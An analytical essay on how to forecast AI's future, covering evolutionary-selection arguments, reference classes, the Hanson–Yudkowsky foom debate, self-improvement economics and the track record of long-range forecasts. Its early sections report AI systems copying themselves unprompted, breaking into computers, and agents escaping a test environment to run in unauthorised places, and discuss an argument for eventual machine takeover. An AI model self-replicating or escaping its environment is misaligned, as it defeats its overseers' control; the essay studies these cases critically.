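On timing, Müller and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to an ecosystem of AI systems. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. He says that opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, left children blind, and that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution.

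Despite this, both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They may disagree more about further restrictions. In a press release, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised, "absolute and complete". This would presumably rule out publishing model weights, and many researchers and companies depend on published weights. Boudry's complaint about the downsides of precaution is much stronger against that proposal than against the ban.

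### Does selection always win in the end?

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes a stronger claim than Hendrycks in *Deconfusing AI and evolution*. He argues that selection will eventually override whatever goals designers give to AI. The argument builds on the work of his mentor Forrest Landry, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People build learning machinery that is self-sufficient, meaning that it can maintain itself and make its own parts.
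2. Its code and parts vary, and variants whose effects on the world help to keep them in existence become more common.
3. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects.
4. The effects therefore build up, and they favour conditions that suit machines, such as temperatures and chemicals that people can't survive.

If this is right, aligning the first machines with human values only postpones human extinction.

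One reader objected that the argument needs a timescale, since the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, but nobody plans around it. Another critic cited India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted using cows for meat, as an example of lasting restraint by a more intelligent species. A defender answered that examples from present society are irrelevant because the argument is about machinery that has become self-sufficient.

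The argument is weakest at its third step. Control doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it removes harmful variants faster than they spread. Ellen's best answer would be the antibiotics argument, that inspection selects for variants that are hard to find. The outcome then depends on whether inspection improves as fast as concealment does. The error-correcting codes that supporters of lock-in propose would help, but they can't fix a machine whose original code has harmful effects that nobody foresaw. Ellen's argument gives a reason to expect a long struggle, but it doesn't prove how the struggle must end.

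The argument also doesn't apply to any existing system, because AI still depends on people to make its chips, run its power stations and repair its data centres.

### What would count as blind selection?

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh complained that breeder and ecosystem scenarios are too vague for a regulator to use. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), they suggest judging whether a system can "become a lineage" by checking whether it can create new instances of itself; pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code; generate new variants; face selection pressure; and reach outside resources such as cloud computers.

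Their list covers breeding as well, since tests that people set can supply the selection pressure. For selection among AI systems to be blind, four things must be true:

1. The systems make copies without a person deciding that they should.
2. The copies inherit differences from one another.
3. Those differences affect which copies survive and multiply, under criteria that no person has set.
4. This continues for enough generations for the differences to build up.

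| Case | What determines which variants spread | Blind selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processing time | Yes, inside a closed simulation |
| Siberian foxes | Breeders' scores for tameness or aggression | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on tests that people chose | No |
| Arithmetic markets | Bankruptcy, under payment rules that people wrote | No, but nobody chose the resulting traits |
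| AI systems copying themselves in tests | No reported competition between variants | No |

As of October 2026, none of the AI systems that Müller and colleagues, Boudry or their readers cite meets all four conditions. The self-copying tests come closest to meeting the first condition, and the arithmetic markets meet the second.

Readers of Boudry's second essay raised another case, from July 2026, in which AI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. One reader called the agents' behaviour effectively self-preservation and replication. The agents did set up new, unauthorised places to run, which meets part of the first condition. But nobody has reported that altered agents multiplied at the expense of others, and the break-in could have happened without that.

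If copies of an escaped agent began to spread, investigators would need to know whether the copies were changing as they spread. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of every version's prompts, memory, tools and modifications. An investigator could then compare the escaped copies with the original and see whether the altered ones had spread further.

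## Which concepts carry over to an event without precedent?

Boudry expects AI development to go much like dog breeding, while Müller and colleagues fear it will go more like the spread of antibiotic resistance. Both place AI in a group of past cases and use that group to predict what happens next. Such a group is called a reference class, and a forecast that relies on it instead of on the details of the case is called an outside view. But every case belongs to many reference classes that give different forecasts, and nothing about the case determines which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

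Someone estimating how long humanity will last could start with mammal species, which typically survive about a million years. Our extinct relatives are a narrower class, but Homo erectus lasted well over a million years and the Neanderthals only a few hundred thousand. The class of species that have built nuclear weapons has one member. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which is good advice for an insurer with records of millions of drivers. But an event without precedent has no narrow class with any statistics, and people who widen the class will do so in different ways.

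### A forecast from age alone

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, tried to forecast without choosing a class. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old, and told a friend there was a 50 per cent chance it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the method, quotes Gott's account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000).

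When Gott published his rule in Nature in 1993, he used a 95 per cent interval. He assumed that an observer sees a thing at no special moment in its existence, so the fraction of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That fraction has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40. If 1/40 has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39/40 has passed, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Therefore

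P(past/39 < future < 39 × past) = 39/40 − 1/40 = 95%.

Homo sapiens is about 200,000 years old. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a 95 per cent chance that the species will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it applies only when the observer doesn't know the thing's age. About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old in the crowd doesn't have an even chance of reaching 120. Once someone knows the age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. Gott's figures are then right only if half the things that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age. This requires the probability of a total lifetime T to fall off as 1/T², which means there is no typical lifespan. Caves therefore recommends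 the rule only when nobody can identify any relevant time scale.

He also offered Gott a bet. In 1999 he recorded the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten, he bet $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If Gott's rule were right, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

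The rule is less absurd for humanity than for a dog, because humanity's lifespan is less well established. But anyone who applies it to humanity is claiming that humanity belongs with things that have no typical lifespan, which is a choice of reference class. A biologist who thinks the million-year lifespan of a typical mammal species is relevant would reject that choice.

### Hanson's jumps in growth

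In late 2008, on a blog they then shared, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a much more specific event. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI doing this below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously, and argued mostly about which concepts to use.

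Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and asked readers what would persuade them to invest. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive than everyone else, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

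He then compared foom with earlier times when growth suddenly sped up and stayed faster. In 2008 he listed animal brains, about 600 million years ago, followed by humans, farming and industry. The table adds the doubling times of the human economy from his papers on growth.

| Growth mode | Began, before 2008 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 million years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years | About 900 years |
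| Industry | 200 years | About 15 years |
| Next mode | Perhaps overdue | A week to a month |

Hanson thought another jump might be overdue because the economy had doubled about eight times before farming, eleven times between farming and industry, and thirteen times between the start of industry and 2008.

The estimate of the next doubling time depends on even less evidence. Growth became about 280 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast with industry. Dividing 15 years by those two numbers gives about three weeks and three months, somewhat slower than Hanson's range. In 2008 Hanson expected the transition to take a few years at most. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster".

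When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of it failing between a quarter and a half.

### Yudkowsky's causes

Yudkowsky thought an outside view works well for some problems and badly for others. He divided problems into three kinds:

- **Every part is precisely predictable.** An engineer can plot the path of the first moon rocket before anyone launches it.
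- **Many past cases have similar causes.** People who plan a project tend to be too optimistic, so they do better to look at how long similar projects took.
- **The underlying causes change.** Past cases no longer help much, and the best anyone can do is to model the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in the last group and called the method a "weak inside view". His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing capability. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If machines that think a million times faster replace the engineers, progress should speed up. He would not say by how much, or whether it would still follow an exponential curve.

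Yudkowsky argued for foom by comparing two ways of pushing a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Evolution had improved human brains and those brains had produced science, but scientists had not redesigned the brain. An AI that improved its own design would add that missing feedback. Yudkowsky expected progress to be flat if the feedback was below some threshold and explosive above it.

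Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had worked out these concepts himself and that hardly anyone else had tested them. Hanson preferred to start with concepts from economics, because economists had spent decades applying theories of growth to real cases. He denied that this was mere analogy, arguing that different questions call for different abstractions and that the useful ones have already worked on related questions. To predict how hard a hammer will be to carry, for example, people consider its weight and volume, but to predict when powered hammers will replace it, they consider price and human effort.

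Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asked how anyone knows which features matter. A thin ten-foot pin has little weight or volume but would be very annoying to carry. People notice this by imagining trying to fit it into a toolbox, so they reason about causes before they choose the features. Similarly, he argued, someone who groups AI with farming and industry has already made a causal judgement and should state it.

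He also distinguished two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it has killed other people, and the other is to know that coniine, the poison in hemlock, stops nerves from controlling muscles. Only the second would work if nobody had drunk hemlock before. A chemist can make that prediction with confidence because the theory has already passed tests on many other molecules. Hanson was asking for a causal theory of that kind, and in 2008 nobody had one for minds that redesign themselves.

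### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another and neither side runs out of analogies. His examples were Metzger's appeal to natural selection, Hanson's to farming and industry, and Kurzweil's to technologies that follow Moore's Law. He found it much easier to talk to Bostrom, because the two of them would suppose that someone builds a particular system and then discuss how it would work.

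In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson claimed only "a useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that better evidence should change. He denied claiming one true analogy or a hidden law that makes jumps in growth arrive on schedule. From the three jumps since the first humans, he inferred that such events are very rare, that the gains have been spread more equally each time, and that better ways of sharing innovations were probably the main cause.

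Hanson added that dozens of things affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth jumped only three times. If there were 60 of them, a new one would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing a jump, before considering its particular features. Yudkowsky would answer that a mind able to redesign itself is nothing like the other 60. Hanson accepted that this would be a new factor and could matter, but he wanted an argument from growth theory that it was unusually powerful.

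Hanson's prior is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the argument, because three events are too few to show what a very different fourth would look like. The claim about sharing is more useful, because people can check whether improvements made by one AI developer spread to the others. If they do, it will be much harder for a single system to get far ahead of the rest.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, which involves working out how often similar events happened in similar situations. But he had heard people use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a bias by intuition, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses still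 involved a reference class. The other methods benefited from the phrase's good reputation, even though the evidence from forecasting research mostly supports the original one.

Kokotajlo recommended naming the actual method instead. Yudkowsky had pointed out to him that a proper reference class needs a large sample and close similarity. By that standard, Hanson's comparison with farming and industry is an analogy. Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time is a trend extrapolation, Gott's rule is a prior, and Yudkowsky's claim about faster engineers comes from a causal model. Knowing the method helps a reader decide what to check, such as whether the trend's causes will continue or whether anyone has tested the model.

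One reader replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a phrase, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his judgement. He can keep that habit and still say which method he is using.

### Scoring the debate

Neither man's main prediction has come true or clearly failed. But both also made smaller predictions, and in 2023 a writer on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, scored the ones that had strong evidence for or against them by then.

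| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better, according to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which was likelier to come first, brain emulation or AI by other means? | Emulation, slightly | AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs converged | No | Hanson |
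| Would improvements to one system spread to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Unclear |

The writer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, or much better if computing power counts for more than the other questions. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. But after 2012, developers made most of their progress by training ever larger systems on ever more hardware. The writer also concluded that Hanson's preference for concepts that had already led to good predictions had held up well.

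Several readers disputed the scores. One said that companies mostly retrain language models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would expect, so he should win the question about sharing. Others replied that researchers do merge models by averaging their weights, but this generally requires models that share a starting point and early training. Another reader addressed computing power by imagining modern research papers sent back to 2008 without the hardware, and thought people would have got quite far. Another noted that a laptop can run a good language model, although training one takes far more computation. The writer answered that a model that doesn't keep learning and falls short of a human is not what Yudkowsky had promised.

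AI systems differ in how much they rely on human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited it as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models, which are much more general than AlphaGo Zero, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

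Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from language models. He wrote in 2021 that events had moved even further from Hanson's view than he had argued in 2008, because systems with simple designs had generalised widely and improved quickly with more computing power. He also said he had been wrong to think fast gains would require self-improvement. Capabilities had grown a great deal without it, which made it more plausible to him that AI could remain for some time at an interesting level below superintelligence.

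The writer searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise and didn't find one. Yudkowsky may well have expected it, but readers in 2008 could not have held him to it. One commenter thought that if people still can't agree on how a prediction turned out, it may never have been much of a prediction.

The scores give some support to Hanson's method, because he used growth economics to predict that designs would converge and improvements would spread. But there are only a few scores, and they aren't independent, since two concern sharing. His mistake about Cyc had little to do with growth theory. Even perfect scores on these questions wouldn't tell us whether an AI that improves itself would speed up.

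### Is the feedback strong enough?

Hanson wrote that growth theory should supply most of the concepts "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". Researchers can now measure some of AI's contribution to AI research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
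| Anthropic researchers' own estimates, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times |
| Choices in AI research on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI on internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

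All of these point to faster AI progress, but none measures it directly. People can misjudge their own productivity, more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and the OpenAI figure measures an input. Even real gains in research needn't feed back strongly into further AI progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI may improve at general tasks without improving at the tasks that hold research back.

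Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a system of the same ability. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. If the increase is smaller, growth slows unless something else speeds it up. This is a precise version of the threshold Yudkowsky described in 2008, and the model comes from the economics of growth that Hanson recommended.

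With some simplifying assumptions, the condition becomes

a × b × c > 1,

where:

- **a** is the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1.
- **b** is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- **c** is how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, c is about 6.5. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

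The threshold for b is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to increase effective research effort by about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency would then roughly double research effort, just enough to keep growth from slowing.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave engineers no clear benefit and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. That works out to about 9 per cent a point; at 15 per cent, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

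The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one of the inputs to research, so the true average may be well below 9 per cent a point. But the rate could also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the rate would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, *a* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. Research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. So the calculation supports "not yet" only weakly.

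Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the feedback can weaken. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or of good data. Each discovery may take more effort than the last, as Chollet said of science and as economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. An AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, and then the world economy might not jump as Hanson predicted.

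It also would not show that one system could far outpace the rest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers that share improvements, and finds that the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single developer is. That outcome would be closer to Hanson's picture of an economy that speeds up together than to Yudkowsky's picture of a lone machine, although Yudkowsky would be right that the feedback could be strong enough to amplify itself.

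AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this. They would also like companies to run randomised trials that give some researchers a more capable model than others and compare how much each group gets done.

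## How have explicit scenarios and general principles fared against events?

Nobody can yet score forecasts about self-improving AI, but people have been making long-run forecasts for decades, and some of the dates have passed. The best known of these came from a computer model that is more than fifty years old.

### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, a loose network of people concerned with global problems. They concluded that if the trends of the time continued, economic and population growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden collapse. They based this on World3, a model of the whole world from 1900 to 2100, developed from earlier work by the engineer Jay Forrester. World3 has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values,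 according to *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012).

World3 works like a set of tanks joined by pipes. Each tank holds a stock, such as people, farmland, factories or minerals still in the ground. At every step, the computer calculates the flows from the current levels and then updates each level:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow).

In the model, the stock of minerals and fossil fuels has no inflow, so it can only shrink. As it does, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting what is left, which leaves less for farms, health services and new factories. Food and services decline, and then the population does. Doubling the stock of resources doesn't prevent a collapse, because the extra industry causes a pollution crisis. To avoid a decline, people in the model also have to choose smaller families and limit industrial output.

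Because the assumptions were written down, critics could attack them one at a time. Nordhaus did this in 1973 with Forrester's earlier model. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, quotes Nordhaus's main charge in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018): "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies."

In an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus listed three faults in Forrester's model. Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. He left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century, enough to multiply it by 4 to 19. He also left out prices, so nobody in the model used less of a resource as it ran short.

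Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation about population and held everything else in it constant. When Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates fell as incomes rose, much as they do in real countries. This is a good answer on population, but the model still lacks prices. Bardi adds that the modellers did use historical data to set their constants, and by 1992 Nordhaus accepted that they had tried to do this for some equations.

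The data still left World3's modellers a lot of choice. In the model, life expectancy depends on health services, food, pollution and crowding. The modellers multiplied these effects together, but American Scientist points out that adding them could have given very different results.

The book's graphs turn down only after 2000. It did not predict that the world would run out of resources by 1990, although people often claim it did. The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, is easier to prove wrong. According to Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, its baseline scenario had food per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40 per cent over three decades, and industrial output per person peaking around 2010. Neither happened. The baseline assumed no major change in policy, but it is hard to think of a change since 1994 big enough to explain the difference.

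Other comparisons have been much more favourable to the model. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, reports that Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with 30 and then 40 years of data, and both times found that the standard run, which ends in collapse, matched best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data on ten variables. She counted a scenario as the closest fit for a variable if it matched better than the others and, with one exception, came within 20 per cent of the real value and 50 per cent of its recent rate of change. When scenarios tied, she counted each of them.

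| Scenario | What it assumes | How it ends | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and limits on industry | No collapse, with high welfare | 3 |

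Herrington's data don't justify much confidence in her conclusion that growth would probably stop within about a decade, because the two best-fitting scenarios hardly differ before 2020, and for several variables all four are still close together. The modellers had also recalibrated World3 in 1992, so the comparison isn't a clean test of what they believed in 1972.

Her figures for food show that a model can be close to the right level while moving in the wrong direction. The business-as-usual value was only 15 per cent too low. But over the last five years, the gap between the modelled and real changes was −342 per cent of the real change, so the modelled change was −2.4 times the real one. Food per person was falling in the model while it rose in the world. The same was true of the other three scenarios.

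Turner's and Herrington's comparisons mostly show that World3 could reproduce decades of growth, which simple extrapolation of earlier trends could also have done. Unlike extrapolation, World3 also predicts when and why growth ends. In the standard run, the steep decline begins in about 2030, so that prediction will soon get a much better test.

### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought a general principle made such models unnecessary. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards people who find more of it, use less of it or invent a substitute. Simon argued that their ingenuity eventually leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened, and that this would hold for any raw material.

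In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues. Ehrlich's group chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and recorded how much of each $200 would buy. If the $1,000 bundle cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

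Simon didn't choose the metals, so he can't have picked ones that favored him. But five metal prices over one decade are close to a single observation, since they all rise and fall with the world economy. The bet also began just after a decade of high commodity prices, and a deep recession soon reduced demand. The price of tin crashed in 1985 partly because an international agreement that had supported it collapsed, which has little to do with ingenuity.

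Economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won the bet in more than 60 per cent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. That doesn't show that he was right either, because most of those periods overlap and they include only about ten separate decades. Simon's principle also doesn't specify how soon prices must fall. He often preferred to measure scarcity against wages, and if a metal's real price stays level while wages double, people need to work only half as long to buy it.

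The principle relies on shortages raising prices, so it applies only to things that have a price. The bet didn't test this limit. In his interview with Oltmans, Nordhaus was fairly relaxed about coal, ores and oil but did not expect markets to deliver clean air and water. When Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet in 1995, they chose 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, so the two sides never agreed on what would count as a loss.

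### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

These two forecasts are a poor sample because they are famous, and the same is true of failed claims of impossibility. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for larger collections of old forecasts but learned little from them. He explains in *How feasible is long-range forecasting* that old forecasts are often too vague to judge or too hard to check, and that they rarely come with probabilities.

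The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected forecasts that avoid these problems. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people who followed world politics how likely it was that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

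The study uses the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The scores below are averages over all three periods.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the next 25 years | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
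| Specialists' score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the overall frequency of change | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

Both groups did better than someone who knew in advance how often changes would happen but not where. This is an achievement, because no forecaster could have known that frequency in 1988 or 1997. The specialists had no advantage on borders but a clear one on nuclear weapons, where their knowledge helped even though the forecasters as a group overestimated how far the weapons would spread.

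The sample is very small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including 4 specialists in nuclear weapons, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 specialists. The five changes in nuclear status involved only three countries, because Tetlock and colleagues asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years and about India in one. The forecasters worked quickly and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero.

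The scores also depend on how a few close calls turned out. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

The researchers chose things that change slowly, in countries where a change was conceivable but far from certain. They wanted to find out whether anyone could forecast anything 25 years ahead, and it seems some people can. They didn't ask forecasters to list premises or apply a principle, so the study can't show which works better. It is also weak evidence about forecasts of AI, which has changed enormously in far less than 25 years.

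### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a record of predictions about technology by people who had thought seriously about the future but hadn't become famous for being right about it. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score their predictions. The firm collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their novels.

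The table uses figures from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out predictions that the scorers found ambiguous. "Difficult" means the prediction went beyond the trend at the time or was oddly detailed.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
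| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to read documents and look at photographs. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right out of 17, and several of his successes were statements that something impossible, such as time travel, wouldn't happen.

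*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". A more exact verdict is hard to reach because the writers gave no probabilities, and a 45 per cent success rate is excellent for predictions that each had a 10 per cent chance but terrible for ones that had a 90 per cent chance. The scorers had to guess how surprising each prediction was when the writer made it, which is difficult for anyone who has grown up with smartphones. Most of the predictions also had no date, so the scorers usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones.

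Researchers judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Those for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but the wrong predictions for 2019 outnumbered the right ones by nearly three to one. He derived most of his predictions by applying his law of accelerating progress to individual technologies, and that law has been a poor guide to when particular products would arrive.

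Luu, a programmer who scored futurists' predictions in 2022, thought a common failing was to apply a few big ideas to every subject with only superficial knowledge of it. Futurists who did this generally did badly, even when the big idea was right. This is some of the most direct evidence on general principles, and it fits Tetlock's earlier finding that forecasters with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many. But Luu chose the successful forecasters for his comparison by trying to remember people with good records, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

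### How the AI 2027 model works

Fifteen years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's long debate, readers had to extract their predictions from it. The predictions in AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, are much easier to find because they are set out month by month, with a separate account of the timeline model. Kokotajlo, the lead author, already had a good reputation for this kind of work. In 2021 he wrote a story about the years up to 2026 that got a surprising amount right about chatbots. That record is less impressive than it looks, because far fewer people would remember the story if it had been wrong.

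The most important event in AI 2027 is the arrival in March 2027 of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does everything the best programmers at an AI company do, but faster and more cheaply. AI systems then take over AI research, and by the end of the year there is a superintelligence. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, but its members' median estimates were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

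AI 2027 estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive in two ways. One was to estimate when AI systems would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and then add time for what makes a real job harder than a test, such as huge code bases and unclear feedback.

The other method used the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best systems could complete 15-minute tasks about 80 per cent of the time. The forecasters estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how quickly systems would reach it. In both methods they also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way, and they ran the calculation thousands of times with different inputs.

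The result depends heavily on whether every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. The group gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings then take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

Suppose T is 4.5 months and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The table shows how long reaching that horizon would take without any speed-up from AI research. The lower row starts from a horizon a thousand times shorter.

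| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 118 months | 42 months |

In the right-hand column, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, so present ability makes hardly any difference to the forecast. Someone who applied this curve to systems that could barely manage a one-second task would still expect a superhuman coder within four years.

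### The critique and the reply

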